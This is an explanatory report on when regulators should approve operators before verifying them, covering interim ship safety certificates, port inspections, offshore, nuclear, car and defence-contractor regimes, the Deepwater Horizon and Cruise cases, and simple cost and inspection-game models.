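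Many dark-fleet owners may not need to exploit section 14. Beckman describes most of the tankers as fraudulently registered or registered in countries that are unable or unwilling to enforce the rules. Lloyd's List, a shipping news service, uncovered a network of more than 50 fraudulent flag operations that supplied fake registration documents and certificates to order. Some ships moved from one fraudulent registry to another within days. An owner who can buy a false certificate has little use for a series of genuine interim ones, so the dark fleet is better evidence of forgery and weak enforcement by flag states than of the repeated use of interim certificates.

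The rules on ship security limit repeated interim certificates. Governments adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code in December 2002, and the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 725/2004* (2004) includes it as an annex. The code's interim certificate also lasts up to six months, but a ship may not have a second one in succession if the flag state, or the body acting for it, judges that one purpose of the request is to avoid full compliance for longer. A port inspector who reaches the same conclusion can treat it as a reason to investigate further. Section 14 of the ISM Code has no such rule, although it came into force only five months before the security code was adopted.

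The security rule's reliance on a judgement about motive is a weakness, because an owner can nearly always give a commercial reason for changing flag. Flag states also differ in how strict they are about the deadline. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *ISPS certificate* page rules out extending a ship security certificate. Panama Maritime Authority's *MMC 359* (2023) tells operators to ask for permission before the interim certificate expires if special circumstances mean they need to postpone the full security check.

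A simpler rule would require a full audit once a ship had spent a total of 12 months on interim certificates, regardless of changes in flag or manager. This would sometimes be hard on an honest buyer who took over a ship in the eleventh month, so a new manager would need at least three months to build up records. The flag state would still only have to check dates, which is easier than working out why an owner wanted another certificate.

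### Inspectors in port

The flag state, or a body acting for it, makes all of the checks described so far. Under port state control, a country inspects foreign ships visiting its ports. The inspectors do not work for the flag state or depend on the ship's owner for business. They can detain a ship until it can sail without endangering the people on board or the environment.

A detention can bring forward part of the full audit. When inspectors detain a ship that has an interim certificate, the society that issued it may carry out an additional audit. By default, the audit must cover at least the deficiencies the inspectors found. The auditor also tests how the system is working, as far as the available records allow. If the inspectors allege a major non-conformity and the society disagrees, the inspectors decide what to do next.

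Inspectors do not reach every ship, however. In 2025, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) inspected 2,507 of the 5,976 eligible foreign ships, or 42%. Since foreign ships generally become eligible only every six months, a ship could easily complete a six-month interim period without an Australian inspection. According to Beckman, dark-fleet tankers stay away from ports where they might be inspected.

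Detention does not always solve the problem either. *Under-performing Ship for June 2026* (2026), from the Tokyo MOU, a group of Asia-Pacific port authorities that coordinate their inspections, lists the *Hong Yun Yong Heng*. Japanese inspectors detained the ship in January, March and May 2026. Australia can refuse port access to repeatedly detained ships, but AMSA did not use this power in 2025.

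Inspectors from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) detained foreign ships 133 times in 2025, or in 4.8% of inspections. They recorded 187 deficiencies serious enough to justify detention. Safety management was the largest category with 50, ahead of watertight and weathertight conditions with 32. In 2024, safety management accounted for a similar share, 51 of 185. AMSA attributes a large proportion of the safety management detentions to failures of planned maintenance. It describes one ship that had no lookout on the bridge during the 8-to-12 night watches, and where neither maintenance nor internal audits were working properly. AMSA released the ship after repairs and an additional audit.

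AMSA indicates that its inspectors record no more than one safety-management deficiency per inspection of a foreign ship. If so, the 50 deficiencies came from 50 detentions, or 38% of the total. The *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), which a panel of four experts wrote for IMO, found a similar share across the wider region, with safety-management deficiencies in 39.4% of the detentions by Tokyo MOU members between 2013 and 2023.

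These figures show that safety management often fails on ships that have certificates for it. They combine ships with interim and full certificates, so they do not show whether it fails more often on ships with interim ones. AMSA would have to compare the detention rates of the two groups to find out. A higher rate among ships with interim certificates still would not prove that the lighter check was the cause, since many of those ships have just changed owners, and an owner may sell a ship because it is in poor condition.

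Most of the detained ships probably had full certificates, because those last up to five years and interim ones last six months. If so, the 50 deficiencies are mainly evidence about ships that had already passed a full audit.

### How reliable the full audit is

Provisional approval of a company is only as useful as the audit that follows, and the expert panel found serious weaknesses in these audits. The panel examined 65 accident investigation reports and found that the safety management system had contributed to the accident in 53 of them. In 26 cases people had not followed written procedures, and in 11 written procedures were lacking. An interim check is least able to detect failures to follow procedures, which a full audit is supposed to find.

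In 50 of the 65 cases, the panel's analysts thought an audit could have identified the fault, although they were less sure in 13 of these. But the analysts already knew what had gone wrong, while an auditor has only a few hours on board to find the fault among everything else on the ship. AMSA's inspectors blame the certifying bodies much less often, and held them responsible for 11 of the 187 detainable deficiencies in 2025. The two results are not directly comparable, because AMSA's figure covers all types of deficiency and its inspectors were judging whether a defect was likely to have existed at the last survey.

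People in the industry told the panel that auditors were often rushed and sometimes combined several audits in one visit. Some said auditors did not ask to see emergency drills. Nearly all the groups interviewed thought the certifying bodies risked a conflict of interest, because the shipping company pays for the audit and can take its business elsewhere. A few groups said they had not experienced such a conflict.

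Audit results also vary between certifying bodies. At one, about 9% of audits between 2019 and 2023 found a non-conformity, compared with 45–50% at another. Differences between the fleets they certify may explain some of this gap, but its size suggests that some auditors are also much stricter than others. A company at the end of its interim period could therefore face a demanding audit or a fairly easy one, depending on which body it hired.

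IMO has started to respond to the study. According to *MSC 110th session*, its safety committee agreed in June 2025 to revise the guidelines on the code for governments and companies, and to use port state control to help make enforcement more consistent.

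## Where other safety regimes place the independent check

A new shipping company passes a light check before its first voyage and a full audit within a year. Regulators of offshore oil, nuclear power, cars and defence contracting put the main check at other points, partly because they check very different things.

| Regime | What the company provides | Who checks it | When | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
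| British offshore installations | A safety case | The regulator | Before operation | The installation may not operate |
| New US nuclear plants | A notice for each completed inspection or test | The regulator, which reviews the notices and inspects a sample of the work | Before fuel goes into the reactor | The company may not load fuel |
| New cars in the US | A label on each car certifying that it meets the standards | The regulator, which tests a sample | After sale | Recall, possibly a fine |
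| New cars in the EU | Technical documents and sample vehicles | A national authority and a test laboratory | Before sale, with some tests afterwards | No approval, or a recall and possibly a fine |
| US defence contractors' cybersecurity | A self-assessed score | An outside assessor, under a phase now suspended | Before a contract award | No contract |

### Offshore installations

In Britain, nobody may operate an offshore oil or gas installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. In this document, the operator argues, with evidence, that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and has controlled the risks. Britain introduced the requirement after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the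 inspections of the platform so superficial that they were of little use as a test of safety.

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the regulator is the Health and Safety Executive acting jointly with a government minister. The operator of a new production platform must submit a safety case at least six months before starting work, and the owner of a mobile drilling rig must submit one at least three months before moving the rig into British waters to operate. Working without an accepted safety case is a criminal offence. Once the installation is running, the operator must follow the procedures in the safety case, and inspectors can order work to stop if there is a serious risk.

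HSE's specialists mainly judge an argument and do not test every valve. The operator must appoint independent people to examine the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, but they may work for the same company if they are sufficiently separate from the managers responsible. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a check by the company's own staff would be a first-party check.

The 2015 regulations treat certain later revisions as part of the accepted case even though they "may take effect without the acceptance of the competent authority". Material changes need fresh acceptance from the regulator, and the operator must review the whole case at least every five years.

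The regime was also more lenient at first than it is now. Operators of existing platforms had until November 1993 to submit their first cases and until November 1995 to have them accepted, so many platforms operated for months or years while officials were still reviewing their cases. Shutting down the North Sea platforms in the meantime would have been extremely expensive.

Accepting a safety case does not ensure that the operator maintains its equipment. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations whose safety cases it had accepted and found many in poor physical condition, with weak maintenance of safety-critical equipment.

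### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a company to build and run a reactor before construction begins, but the company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets the criteria in its licence. The hazard to the public begins when the fuel is loaded, so the NRC can approve the project years in advance without exposing anyone to an unchecked reactor.

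The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out and the result each one must reach. For the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* gives 398 items for Unit 3, and Georgia Power's *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 4* (2023) gives 364 for Unit 4.

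The company does most of this work itself and notifies the NRC as it finishes each item. The NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria Closure Verification Process* guides staff in deciding whether to accept these notices. The company must also send a list of unfinished items as fuel loading approaches, a correction if something undermines an item it has already reported, and a final notice when everything is complete. The NRC publishes most of the notices with its staff's evaluation forms, so outsiders can see what the company claimed and whether the NRC accepted it.

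Alongside this paperwork, NRC inspectors examine a sample of the construction. At Vogtle they reviewed selected procedures and records, observed activities and interviewed staff. The NRC ranks the items and concentrates on those where an undetected fault would matter most. For the rest, it relies on the company's written assurance, backed by records the NRC can inspect. The company also states in its final notice that it knows of nothing that would require a correction.

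The inspections at Vogtle found faults. NRC (2021) reported that the builder had failed to keep safety-related electrical circuits at least an inch from other cables inside switchgear cabinets. The NRC saw no immediate danger because there was no fuel in the reactor, but the company had to resolve the problem before it could load any. According to an NRC statement in TMIA's *NRC Increases Oversight at Vogtle Unit 3*, the agency rated its two findings low to moderate in significance and scheduled an extra inspection to verify that the company had understood and corrected the cause. An inspector who found the same fault in a working reactor would have had to make the much harder decision of whether to shut it down.

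### Cars

An American car maker can sell a new model without anyone else approving its safety first. The maker certifies, on a label attached to each car, that the car meets federal safety standards. It must take reasonable care that the certification is true, but it does not have to send test results to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), before sale. NHTSA buys a selection of new vehicles and pays laboratories to test them. If a model fails, the maker must recall it and repair it free of charge, and may also have to pay a fine. Most recalls are started by the makers, who must report a safety defect or a breach of a standard within five working days of identifying it.

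Testing a sample works better for cars than for ferries. Cars of the same model are nearly identical, so a crash test of one reveals a lot about the others, and the standards set numerical limits for the injury measurements taken from the dummy. Ferry operators may differ widely even when their declarations use the same wording. A recall can also fix cars already on the road, although it comes too late for people already injured.

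The European Union requires approval before a car model can be sold. Under a 2018 regulation, the maker gives a national authority technical documents and provides vehicles that represent the model. A laboratory designated by the authority tests the vehicles or witnesses the tests. After approval, the maker issues a certificate with each car declaring that it matches the approved type, so the EU also relies on the maker's assurance for individual cars, supported by checks on production. Makers choose which country's authority to apply to and pay for the testing, which raises the same concern about conflicts of interest as ship audits do.

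Prior approval did not stop Volkswagen from selling about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. European authorities had approved the cars, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had approved those sold in America, where a certificate is required before sale for emissions, though not for crash safety. The deception came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. After the scandal, the EU kept its approval before sale and added checks on cars already on the market, which are harder for a manufacturer to prepare for. Its 2018 regulation requires each country to check at least one such vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered the year before.

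### Defence contractors

For years, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, took its contractors' word that they met its cybersecurity requirements. Many contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. Their contracts required them to protect it with 110 security controls from a federal standard by the end of 2017, but no one routinely checked that they had.

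At the request of the Secretary of Defense, the Department of Defense's inspector general eventually checked how contractors protected sensitive information, in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). The auditors picked 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million but could evaluate contracts at only nine. They found that contractors did not consistently apply required controls such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password).

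Nine contractors are too few to show how common such failures were. The audit's other main finding does not depend on the sample size. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defence agencies had no processes for verifying whether companies were using the controls. Without them, an agency could not have known which contractors were careful, or whether a false assurance was deliberate.

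The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it introduced in 2020 and began to phase into contracts on 10 November 2025. Level 1 covers basic safeguards, Level 2 covers all 110 controls, and Level 3 adds 24 more and requires a government assessment every three years. In the first phase, contractors assessed themselves at Levels 1 and 2. From 10 November 2026, according to the schedule SecurityWeek described, companies seeking new contracts that required Level 2 certification would need an assessment by an outside organization.

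CMMC includes a form of provisional approval. A contractor that scores at least 88 out of 110 at Level 2 can receive conditional status, which lets it win contracts, if the controls it lacks are mostly minor. It then has 180 days to put those controls in place and pass a second assessment of them. If it misses the deadline, its status expires and it cannot win further contracts at that level until it obtains a new status.

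However, a contractor that assessed itself the first time may also carry out the second assessment. In that case, the contractor must finish the work within 180 days, but no outsider has to confirm that it has. An interim ship certificate has a stronger deadline, because the company cannot replace the certificate without an outside auditor.

The third-party phase did not begin in November 2026 because the Department of War had suspended it on 13 July, effective immediately. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the suspension, kept the self-assessments and ordered a 60-day review. On 3 September the department told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The suspension was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18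 November.

The department said the programme was imposing prohibitive costs and driving innovative companies out of defence work. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration put the cost for some firms at nearly $600,000 and said more than 100,000 small businesses were affected. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000.

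That quote covered the assessor's fee, preparation for the assessment, and any fixes needed to pass. A contractor holding this information already had to do much of the preparation. A company that saves money by leaving the controls out is breaching its contract, so it is misleading to count the money spent on those controls as a cost of verification. That cost includes only the assessor's fee and the time spent on the assessment, and the published totals do not separate these from the other expenses.

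The shortage of assessors is a more convincing reason for delay. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, urged the department to address outside factors that could hinder the programme. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, but only 92 assessment organizations were authorised by December 2025, or one for about every 870 contractors. Since certification lasts three years, each organization would have to complete about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

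The quality of the assessors was also uncertain. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process for verifying that the Cyber AB, the private body that authorises assessment organizations, approved only those that met all the requirements. The assessments were meant to end the department's reliance on contractors' unchecked statements, but the department was relying on the Cyber AB's approvals without checking them.

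During the pause, the department says it will enforce the standard through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". Contractors are still liable for false statements under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a 3 November settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that they sought payment between January 2018 and October 2024 while knowing they had not met cybersecurity requirements, and that they submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not allege a data breach. No court tested the allegations because the companies settled, but if they are accurate, the failures lasted almost seven years.

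Some evidence suggests that contractors doubt their own scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports a survey in which self-assessed scores reached a record high while confidence in their accuracy fell by 24 percentage points. The survey came from CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and so benefits when contractors doubt their compliance.

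Some large contractors may still require outside checks of their subcontractors even if the government does not. In a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing their third-party requirements for subcontractors, and another 39.5% had not decided, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin has an obvious interest in the answer, but prime contractors also have a reason to require the checks, since a leak from a subcontractor can damage their own programmes.

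The department could also shrink the queue by requiring the check of fewer companies. The head of the five-person company testified that he and the department's own task force had both concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information would do most to reduce the number of firms facing these costs. At present, agencies may mark a whole package of drawings as sensitive when only a small part needs protection, so a machine shop that needs one drawing has to secure the whole package. By late October the task force had set out short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Requiring fewer checks resembles the Australian review panel's proposal to certify only riskier boats.

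### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. The explosion killed eleven people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The last defence against such an accident was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. It included blind shear rams, steel blades designed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well.

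US rules already required an application for a drilling permit to include information showing that these blades could shear the drill pipe in the hole under the maximum pressure the operator expected at the surface. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's application without this information. The MMS engineer who reviewed the application told the official inquiry in May 2010 that he had not received the proof and could not recall ever being told in training to look for it.

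On paper, the law required verification before approval. As in British law, the operator had to prove its case and could not drill without the regulator's consent. But the regulator did not ask for the proof, so the stricter rule gave no more assurance that the blades would work than a permit without it. The permit arguably gave less assurance than the Australian declaration, because BP had not signed a statement that the blades would work.

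MMS's failure was a missing check, not misplaced trust in a false statement. BP did make a false statement later, about the size of the spill. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and to obstructing Congress by understating how fast the oil was flowing after the explosion. Punishing that lie did not close the gap in the permit process, which would have been just as dangerous with an honest applicant.

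The missing document might not have prevented the disaster. Engineers who examined the recovered preventer found that the drill pipe had buckled and moved off-centre, so the blades could not close fully and seal the well. The required proof was about the strength needed to cut the pipe, and BP might have supplied a sound calculation for pipe in the middle of the hole. A reviewer who asked for evidence might also have asked about pipe in other positions, but the rule did not require that.

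Later in 2010, the government tightened the rule by requiring applicants to send verification from an independent third party that the blades could cut any drill pipe in the hole. The original weakness remained, because an official still had to notice if the document was missing.

### Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran robotaxis in San Francisco under permits from two state agencies. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether Cruise's cars could use public roads without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether Cruise could carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

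To get the DMV's permit for public use, a company had to certify that its vehicles were designed to obey traffic law and that it was satisfied from its own tests that they were safe for public roads. It also had to provide a summary of its testing, a plan for dealing with the police and fire services, and proof that it could pay $5 million in damages. The DMV reviewed these documents, but the rules did not require it or any independent body to test how the cars drove. Federal regulators did not approve the vehicles either, because in the US car makers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA has no safety standard for automated driving.

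On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Engineers Cruise later hired found that the vehicle's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and so ordered the car to pull over instead of staying where it was.

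Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed it video that ended with the first stop and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use with immediate effect, saying the vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The same day, the commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver.

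Cruise disputed part of this account, saying it had shown the DMV the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. The firm found that employees had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not described it aloud. It criticised Cruise's leadership and its hostile attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that employees had intended to mislead them. Cruise paid for the investigation, so the firm's conclusion about intent deserves some caution. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000.

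Because there was no independent check, cars with this fault reached the streets. Even complete candour on 3 October would not have helped the woman who had already been injured. Cruise's dishonest, incomplete account then delayed the response, and its cars stayed on the road for 22 days after the collision, with a fault that might have led one of them to drag someone else.

A test before the permit might not have found the fault, since few examiners would think of a pedestrian thrown under the car by another vehicle. But they could reasonably have asked the more general question of how the car decides whether to move after it has hit someone. An independent examiner with access to Cruise's simulations could have tested this in many scenarios without putting anyone at risk.

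The DMV had granted the permits largely on Cruise's word, but the permits still let the agency stop the cars on the day it decided to. Besides the $500,000, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and $112,500 to settle with the commission. These penalties were a far smaller threat to the company than losing access to the streets, because its business depended on driving there.

### What waiting costs

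A strict early check also has victims, but they are harder to identify because they were harmed by not receiving something in time. Drug regulation offers some of the best measurements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not let a company sell a new drug until it has reviewed the evidence that the drug is safe and effective. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees, use the money to hire more reviewers, and commit to deadlines. Congress's auditors found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

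Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons was about 56,000 years of life. On these figures, patients had lost far more years of life to the earlier delays than to the extra speed.

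This supports quick approval, but not approval without a check. The FDA still reviewed every drug before sale, and it became faster mainly because it had more reviewers. Deadlines may also carry risks. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data. The benefits of speed are also unusually large for drugs, since a seriously ill patient may have no alternative, while a tourist who cannot take a particular boat trip can do something else.

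The last step of the nuclear process took only days. Southern Nuclear, the Southern Company subsidiary responsible for Vogtle, finished submitting its notices for Unit 3 on 29 July 2022, and the NRC gave permission to load fuel five days later. For Unit 4 the gap was eight days, from 20 July to 28 July 2023. The two reactors entered service about seven years behind the original schedule, mainly because of construction problems, although repairs to faults that inspectors found must have caused some of the delay.

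The NRC could answer quickly because it had been reviewing notices and inspecting work throughout construction. An offshore operator can also finish building its platform while HSE reads the safety case, so the six-month notice period need not add six months to the project. Both arrangements depend on having enough qualified staff at the right time. The NRC kept its own inspectors at the Vogtle site, which is practical for two reactors but would be much harder for 80,000 defence contractors.

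## When approval before verification is worth the risk

Verifying operators before approval delays the honest ones, while approving them first exposes the public to the unsafe ones. A short calculation compares both losses in the same units and shows which facts the choice depends on.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of trusting

Suppose a regulator has a pile of signed assurances. Some share of them, q, are untrue, either because the signer lied or because the signer made a mistake. Each month that a compliant operator works brings a benefit of b, and checking first would delay it by D months. Each month that a non-compliant operator works brings expected harm of h, and it works for T months before an inspector catches and stops it. The average loss per assurance is then:

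- cost of waiting = (1 − q) × b × D
- cost of trusting = q × h × T

Approving operators before verification does harm only when they are non-compliant. The only benefit is that compliant operators can start sooner, because nobody loses when an unsafe operator starts late.

Let q be 0.2, b 10,000, D 3 and h 4,000. Waiting costs 0.8 × 10,000 × 3, or 24,000. Trusting costs 0.2 × 4,000, or 800, for every month that a non-compliant operator goes on working. Trusting is therefore cheaper only if T is under 30 months. The limit moves a long way when one of the other numbers changes:

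| Change to the example | Trusting is cheaper if T is under |
|---|---|
| None | 30 months |
| One assurance in ten is untrue | 67.5 months |
| Four assurances in ten are untrue | 11.25 months |
| Monthly harm is ten times greater | 3 months |
| The wait for a check is one month | 10 months |

A regulator can also shorten the queue, as the FDA did when it hired more drug reviewers (last row). A shorter wait reduces the benefit of approving operators on written assurances before verification.

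T depends on how the regulator inspects. If it visited 7.8% of operators at random each year, about the Australian rate of inspections per vessel, a non-compliant operator would work for an average of about 49 months of a five-year certificate. This generously assumes that every visit reveals the truth and that renewal stops any operator the inspectors have missed. In the example, trusting would cost about 39,000 per assurance, well above the 24,000 for waiting. Fully checking every operator at 12 months, the limit for a new shipping company, would reduce the cost of trusting to at most 9,600.

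The calculation assumes that the early check is accurate, but an inspector with no operating records to read will miss some faults, so waiting does not remove all the harm. It also uses the same q for both policies. In practice, reading every safety plan before approval probably deters some applicants who have no plan, which asking only for a signature does not do. These simplifications bias the result in opposite directions, and there is no general reason to expect them to cancel out.

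Nobody will know b, h and q exactly. But the regulator largely controls T, and if it approves operators on trust, it should be able to state T's value.

### Harm that stopping does not undo

The calculation so far covers only harm that builds up month by month and ends when the operator stops. Some harm happens on the first day or continues after the operator has gone. If K is the expected amount of this harm for each non-compliant operator, the cost of trusting becomes q × (h × T + K). In the example, once K is more than 120,000, trusting costs more than waiting even if the inspector arrives the morning after approval, so hiring more inspectors for later checks would not help.

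Very large but unlikely accidents cause a different problem, because the regulator cannot test its estimate of h before the deadline has passed. A monthly chance of one in 10,000 of an accident that costs 40 million gives the same h as before, 4,000. If the true chance is one in 1,000, h is 40,000 and the limit on T falls from 30 months to three. Even at this higher risk, an operator has a 97% chance of getting through 30 months without an accident, so experience would not reveal the mistake in time.

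In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) model a regulator that learns whether an activity is harmful only after it has begun, and can then pay to undo it. They find that the regulator should allow the activity and reconsider later unless it both expects the activity to do more harm than good and would have to pay more than a certain amount to undo it.

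A project that looks bad on average can be worth trying. Imagine one with a 40% chance of gaining 10 a year and a 60% chance of losing 10 a year. After one year the regulator knows whether the project is good or bad, and it has four more years to run. The trial year loses 2 on average. If stopping is free, the regulator keeps the project only when it is good, and the 40% chance of four good years is worth 16, so approval is worth 14 overall. The regulator will have to stop the project 60% of the time, so approval remains worthwhile until the cost of stopping reaches about 23.

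This is probably the best theoretical argument for approving first, but it assumes that the truth will come out by itself once the activity begins. That is reasonable for the effects of a company merger on prices. But a ferry's evacuation procedure can be useless for years without anyone noticing, so in safety regulation, approving first produces information only if someone then inspects the operation.

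Stopping an operator can also become harder over time. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that a firm may deliberately make a reversal harder, and suggest that Facebook did so by integrating its platform with WhatsApp after regulators had approved the purchase. This may also happen without any effort by the operator, because by the third year it has employees, regular customers and perhaps an island that depends on its ferry, and a regulator will hesitate to stop it for faults that would have kept it from starting. However, Ottaviani and Wickelgren also show that the threat of a later reversal can deter firms from projects that would have been good on average, so a regulator sometimes does better by promising not to reconsider. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) compare liability, withdrawal and prior authorisation in *Regulation with Experimentation*, and likewise favour lenient authorisation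 wherever regulators use it.

An older line of work supports waiting. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The economists Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea for land development. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that, in their setting, knowledge about the consequences would arrive with time whether or not anyone built. If so, the case for postponing an irreversible step is stronger.

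The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different sources of information. A regulator that can learn something by waiting should wait before doing anything it cannot undo, but waiting does not help if it can learn only from operation. A safety system contains both kinds of information, which supports the order used for ships, where documents are checked before the first voyage and records afterwards.

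### The penalty has to exceed the saving

An operator that signs a false statement saves money, perhaps by not training its crew. Let s be the saving, d the chance that the regulator detects the falsehood before the certificate runs out, and F the penalty. Lying loses the operator money on average if d × F is greater than s.

If a regulator visits 7.8% of operators at random each year, an operator that makes a false statement has about a one in three chance of being detected within five years. If the false statement saves the operator 50,000 over that time, the penalty has to be about 150,000 to make honesty cheaper.

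That figure holds only if every visit reveals the falsehood, every detection leads to the full penalty, and the chance of a visit is the same each year, whatever happened the year before. The operator must also know the odds, care only about its average gain or loss, and mind a fine in the fifth year as much as one tomorrow. If only one detection in four led to the penalty, the penalty would have to be about 600,000.

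Inspectors' mistakes also raise the required penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that false alarms weaken deterrence as much as missed violations do. If inspectors sometimes penalise compliant operators, operators gain less from complying because they may be fined anyway. Suppose inspectors miss three violations in ten and wrongly find fault with one compliant operator in ten. The penalty then has only six-tenths of its usual effect, so it needs to be about 250,000.

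Actual fines can be far smaller. The larger of the two fines in the Horizontal Falls case was $15,000, for safety offences that did not include a false statement. With a one-in-three chance of detection, a fine of that size would deter only an operator who stood to save less than about $5,000. Losing the certificate usually costs an operator more than the fine, as it did for Cruise, so F should include the operator's lost profit. The power to withdraw approval is therefore part of the deterrent as well as a way to end the harm.

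A regime that fails this test leaves honest operators competing against rivals who save money by lying. Most operators will not necessarily lie, since many people tell the truth even when they could profit by lying.

### When inspectors respond to operators

The deterrence condition treats the inspection rate as fixed, but inspectors also react to what operators do. Game theorists have studied this interaction since the arms control talks of the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

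*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the basic inspection game. An operator decides whether to break a rule, and an inspector decides whether to inspect. In the symbols used above, breaking the rule saves the operator s but brings a penalty of F if the inspector inspects. Inspecting costs the inspector k, and catching a violation brings a reward of r. The penalty is larger than the saving (F > s), and the reward is larger than the cost of inspecting (r > k).

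Neither side can settle on one choice. If the inspector always inspects, the operator complies, and inspecting is wasted effort. If the inspector stops, the operator breaks the rule, and inspecting is worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, each side randomizes at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from changing. The inspector is indifferent when the violation rate times r equals k, so the violation rate is k/r. The operator is indifferent when the inspection rate times F equals s, so the inspection rate is s/F.

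Surprisingly, the penalty does not affect the violation rate. Let k be 2,000, r 20,000, s 50,000 and F 150,000. One operator in ten breaks the rule, and inspectors check a third of all operators. If the government doubles the penalty to 300,000, inspectors check only a sixth, but one operator in ten still breaks the rule, so the public is no safer. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) offers this as an explanation for the many field studies that could not show that tougher punishment reduces crime. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) states that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. To reduce violations in this model, a government would have to make inspections cheaper or reward inspectors more for what they find.

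Ishikawa and Fontanari doubt that penalties are so useless. They simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy peers who are doing better. Chance eventually pushes everyone towards the same choice, and heavy penalties make that choice more likely to be obeying the law. Penalties only slightly above the gain from breaking the law also worked, while moderate ones worked least well.

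The result for very scarce inspectors is more troubling. Penalties no longer made a difference, and if violations were rare at the start, everyone ended up breaking the law. Inspectors found too few violations to justify inspecting, so they stopped before violations spread. These are simulations of a simple game, and no real agency pays its inspectors for each violation they find. But an agency with few inspectors and a well-behaved industry would face a similar temptation to send them elsewhere.

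A regulator can commit in advance to a random inspection schedule. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) models an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover and an operator who can count the visits. In this model, the commitment leads the operator to obey the law as long as any visits remain. If the inspector has one visit to use in five years and the penalty equals the gain from a violation, von Stengel's formula gives a one-in-six chance of a visit in each of the first four years and a one-in-three chance in the fifth.

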